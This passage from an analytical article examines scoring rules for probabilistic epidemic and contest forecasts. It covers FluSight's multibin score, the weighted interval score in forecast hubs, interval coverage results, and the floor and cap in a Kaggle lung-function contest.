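| Illness 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Illness 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Illness 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week of onset | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Week of peak | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

Many of the altered illness forecasts were rows of spikes separated by gaps with no probability. Unlike the whole-number spikes on Metaculus, these spikes misstate the forecaster's belief, and the forecasts would be of little use to a health official.

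Nicholas Reich and other FluSight researchers replied in *PNAS* with "Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability". They acknowledged that the score is improper but disagreed with Bracher about how much weight to give its usefulness in public health. Health officials can easily understand the probability that a forecast gave to values within half a point of the truth, and the ordinary log score doesn't supply it. But this is a weak reason to rank teams by that probability, since anyone can calculate it from an honest distribution. Bracher recommended ranking teams by a proper score and publishing simpler measures alongside it.

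Starting with the 2019–20 season, the CDC counted only the correct bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to this exchange.

### Did the multibin score make forecasts narrower?

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but he thought it could happen by accident. Forecasters often tune a model to the contest's measure, and tuning to the multibin score might make a model's forecasts too narrow. At least one team avoided this. In *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) chose the weights for their combined forecast with the ordinary log score because it is proper.

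The 2016–17 forecasts don't show a general tendency towards narrowness. Bracher and Reich later examined them together, with Evan Ray and Tilmann Gneiting, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. They focused on one-week-ahead forecasts from two models, KCDE and SARIMA. KCDE's 80% intervals covered every outcome that season and SARIMA's covered 88%, so both models' intervals were somewhat wide. One season of weekly outcomes is a small sample, so SARIMA's excess coverage could be luck.

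Two other models, both named FluOutlook, had accurate central estimates but distributions that were too narrow and too light in the tails. Their log scores were exceptionally poor, even when clipped at −10, but they did comparatively well on the multibin score, the CRPS and interval scores. An organiser selecting models by log score would have dropped them, but might have kept them using any of the other scores. All the scores agreed on the three best models out of 26, so the choice of score mattered mainly for lower-ranked models.

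### From bins to intervals

When the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting predictions of deaths in 2020, it asked teams for 23 quantiles instead of bins. These give a median and 11 central intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. The hub scored them with the weighted interval score, or WIS, which combines the interval scores with the absolute error of the median:

WIS = ( ½ |x − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ ) / (K + ½).

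Here m is the median, x is the outcome, K is the number of intervals, and ISₖ is the interval score at level 1 − αₖ. The WIS is proper, and lower scores are better. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approaches the CRPS.

The reasons for the change were partly practical. The same bins have to suit every place and week, and COVID-19 deaths varied too much for teams under time pressure to agree on a set. Quantiles avoid that problem but give no density, so a log score would require guessing the distribution's shape between them and beyond the outermost ones, where the guess would matter most. With about 50 states, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average of one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals, and the assumed tail could largely determine the model's average log score.

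Like the CRPS, the WIS rewards near misses, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues consider useful to people who plan for an epidemic. They compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 beds are needed, the log score slightly favours the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its tail is heavier. The WIS, for which lower is better, favours the second (87.8 against 103.9). A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Both fall far short of 190, but the second forecast is more useful. Bracher, Ray and colleagues accept that the log score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

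The WIS does not need clipping because its penalty, like the CRPS's, grows only in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

WIS also gives teams little reason to get the outermost intervals right. Suppose a forecaster's belief is a normal distribution, and the reported intervals match it except for the 95% and 98% ones, which are both 27% too short. The 95% interval then covers 85% of outcomes, but the expected WIS is only about 0.7% worse. A small improvement in the central estimate would more than make up for that.

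### Missing forecasts in the hubs

Forecast hubs did not continue FluSight's early practice of giving −10 for a missed week. They commonly report a relative WIS, where a value below 1 means better than a baseline. One way to calculate it, used in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined real-time COVID-19 forecasts*, is to take the ratio of each pair of forecasters' average scores on the dates both covered, then average the ratios geometrically. A missing forecast then receives no score, and a team gains nothing just from forecasting in quiet weeks, when everyone's errors are small.

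For the 2023–24 influenza season, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* instead divided the geometric mean of each model's WIS by the baseline's geometric mean on the corresponding forecasts. It left out models that submitted less than 75% of the possible forecasts.

This corrects for a question's difficulty, but it still averages only over answered questions, so it rewards selective skipping. For example, suppose a model's WIS is 0.7 times the baseline's on three-quarters of its forecasts and 1.1 times the baseline's on the rest, which fall around the peak. Its relative WIS is 0.78 if it submits everything and 0.70 if it skips the peak, and it still meets the 75% requirement. The skipped intervals would probably be its widest. A team would have to know in advance which weeks to skip, and there is no sign in CDC's evaluation that any team tried.

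### Coverage in the forecast hubs

FluSight moved to forecasts of hospital admissions after the pandemic, and CDC combined the teams' forecasts by taking the median at each quantile. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this combined forecast over three seasons, along with six alternatives that gave more weight to models with a better WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks. The table covers forecasts for states and territories.

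| Season | Coverage of the median's 50% intervals | Coverage of the median's 95% intervals | Coverage of the six weighted alternatives' 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 46.3% | 81.2% | 81.5–88.4% |
| 2023–24 | 50.7% | 92.1% | 94.2–95.8% |
| 2024–25 | 61.3% | 91.4% | 93.4–94.9% |

The 95% intervals were too narrow in every season. In 2024–25 the 50% intervals were too wide, so a single multiplier on the width could not have corrected both errors. The same pattern appears when a normal curve is fitted to outcomes with heavier tails.

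Weighting the models by WIS brought the coverage of 95% intervals closer to the stated level in all 18 cases. Selecting models by a score close to the CRPS therefore doesn't have to make forecasts narrower, even though the score penalises narrow extremes lightly. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the weighted forecasts included only models that had submitted in every week of the training window and so combined a different set of models from the ordinary median.

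Individual models did worse than the combined forecast. In 2023–24, only nine models, including CDC's combined forecast, had 95% intervals that covered more than 90% of outcomes. Coverage was lowest at the end of December, when admissions peaked. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most influenza models in 2024–25 also had outer intervals that were too narrow. COVID-19 models had the same tendency, but their coverage was closer to the stated levels.

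*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) found that the intervals of Europe's combined forecast were reliable overall but somewhat too narrow, especially in some countries. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 90% intervals had close to the right coverage and that 50% intervals often contained more than half of the outcomes. The English forecasters also used a version of the WIS, so the score doesn't always lead to intervals that are too narrow.

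FluSight's results don't clearly show that forecasts went from too wide under the log score to too narrow under the WIS, because FluSight changed what it asked teams to forecast at about the same time as it changed the score. Teams first forecast illness levels, which had a long history of fairly regular seasons, and later hospital admissions, which had a short history disrupted by the pandemic. The measures of performance also differ, since Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, had to evaluate the older seasons with a log score and the newer ones with relative WIS.

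Modellers' own decisions also affected the widths of the intervals. Delphi's linear model extrapolated the last four weeks of data, and the group chose by hand how to truncate the model's past errors to give the intervals a reasonable width. Another Delphi model took its 1% and 99% quantiles entirely from earlier seasons, excluding two unusual ones during the pandemic. A season larger than those in the record would have fallen outside such intervals whatever score the hub used.

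The 2019–20 season is a better test of how a scoring rule affects forecasts, because CDC stopped counting neighbouring bins but kept the target the same. If teams had been tuning their models to the multibin score, their illness forecasts should have become wider relative to their errors that season. The comparison would still have problems, because teams update their models every year and COVID-19 disrupted the end of the season.

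### A floor and a cap in a lung-function contest

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, used a different limit in 2020 for a contest from the Open Source Imaging Consortium (OSIC). Entrants predicted the lung capacity of patients with pulmonary fibrosis, in millilitres, and stated a spread σ for each prediction. The score was the log score of a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ. If Δ is the absolute error,

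score = −√2 Δ/σ − ln(√2 σ),

except that Kaggle replaced any σ below 70 with 70 and any Δ above 1,000 with 1,000.

Without those limits, the best spread follows from the expected score. If m is the expected absolute error, the derivative with respect to σ is √2 m/σ² − 1/σ, which is zero at

σ = √2 m.

An entrant who expects to miss by 150 millilitres on average should therefore state a spread of 212 millilitres. The best expected score is −1 − ln(2m), where m is the average miss, which gives −6.70 here. Stating half the best spread lowers the expected score by 0.31 nats, and stating double lowers it by 0.19. With a normal distribution, the losses would be 0.81 and 0.32, so the Laplace version penalizes a misstated spread less, particularly one that is too narrow.

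The next table shows what the two limits remove.

| Stated spread | Error | Score without limits | Score with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −3.34 | −4.60 |
| 20 | 100 | −10.41 | −6.62 |
| 20 | 1,500 | −109.41 | −24.80 |
| 70 | 1,500 | −34.90 | −24.80 |
| 200 | 100 | −6.35 | −6.35 |
| 200 | 1,500 | −16.25 | −12.72 |

The 70-millilitre floor on the spread removes the reward for very narrow forecasts and most of the penalty for them. No score can exceed −4.60, and a stated spread of 20 scores the same as one of 70. The floor matters only to entrants who expect to miss by less than 70/√2, or about 49 millilitres, on average. Unlike a floor under the density, it doesn't reward trimming the tails. An entrant who believes the spread is 30 loses nothing by reporting it, but any other value up to 70 would score equally well, so submitted spreads below 70 are uninformative.

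The cap changes the best report by replacing the expected error in the formula with the expected capped error, so rare, very large errors count for less. Suppose an entrant expects an average error of 150 millilitres on 95% of patients and 3,000 on the rest. The best spread is 414 without the cap and 272 with it. For a Laplace belief, the cap reduces the best spread by only about 0.1% if the expected error is 150, and by 8% if it is 400. The cap has a noticeable effect only for entrants who are very unsure or expect occasional enormous errors.

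Entrants in such a contest can raise their scores by predicting lung capacity better or by stating their uncertainty better, so a high score alone doesn't show which they did well. Suppose half the patients are easy to predict, with an average error of 75, and half are hard, with an average error of 225. Using the best single spread for everyone gives an expected score of −6.70. Using the right spread for each group raises it to −6.56, about the same gain as cutting every error by 13%.

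### Exoplanets and the missing comparison group

The 2024 Ariel Data Challenge, linked to a European Space Agency mission, posed a similar task. Entrants analysed simulated observations of planets around other stars and were scored by a Gaussian log-likelihood, the log score for a normal distribution. *NeurIPS 2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (Blanchard, Casino and Gierschendorf, 2025) describes one team's entry and reports that the method used to estimate uncertainty changed the score by several percentage points. The team favoured methods that would generalise over ones tuned to the contest, so this effect does not come only from tuning for rank. But a better score could come from widening spreads that were too narrow, narrowing ones that were too wide, or matching spreads to the right observations.

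Outliers also affect the normal version more than OSIC's Laplace version. The best spread is the root-mean-square error under the normal score and √2 times the average absolute error under the Laplace score. If 30 predictions each miss by 100 units, the best common spread is 100 under the normal score and 141 under the Laplace score. If one of them misses by 1,000 instead, the normal spread more than doubles to 207, while the Laplace spread rises by 30% to 184.

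These calculations show what each rule rewards, but contest results alone can't show how much entrants responded. Everyone in a contest is scored by the same rule, so there is no comparison group to show what the same people would have submitted under another. Bracher's altered forecasts come closest, because he held the beliefs and outcomes fixed and optimised the reports for a particular score. But he chose the reports himself, so his result measures how much teams could have gained by altering their forecasts, not how much they actually altered them.

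A straightforward experiment could test the OSIC limits by training one model on the same patients under four scoring rules: with both the floor and the cap, with only one of them, and with neither. Each version would be repeated from several random starting points. Calculating the coverage of the model's intervals on new patients would show whether either limit affects their width. The result would apply only to that model and those patients. Learning how human entrants respond when they can see a leaderboard would require randomly assigning teams to different scoring rules.
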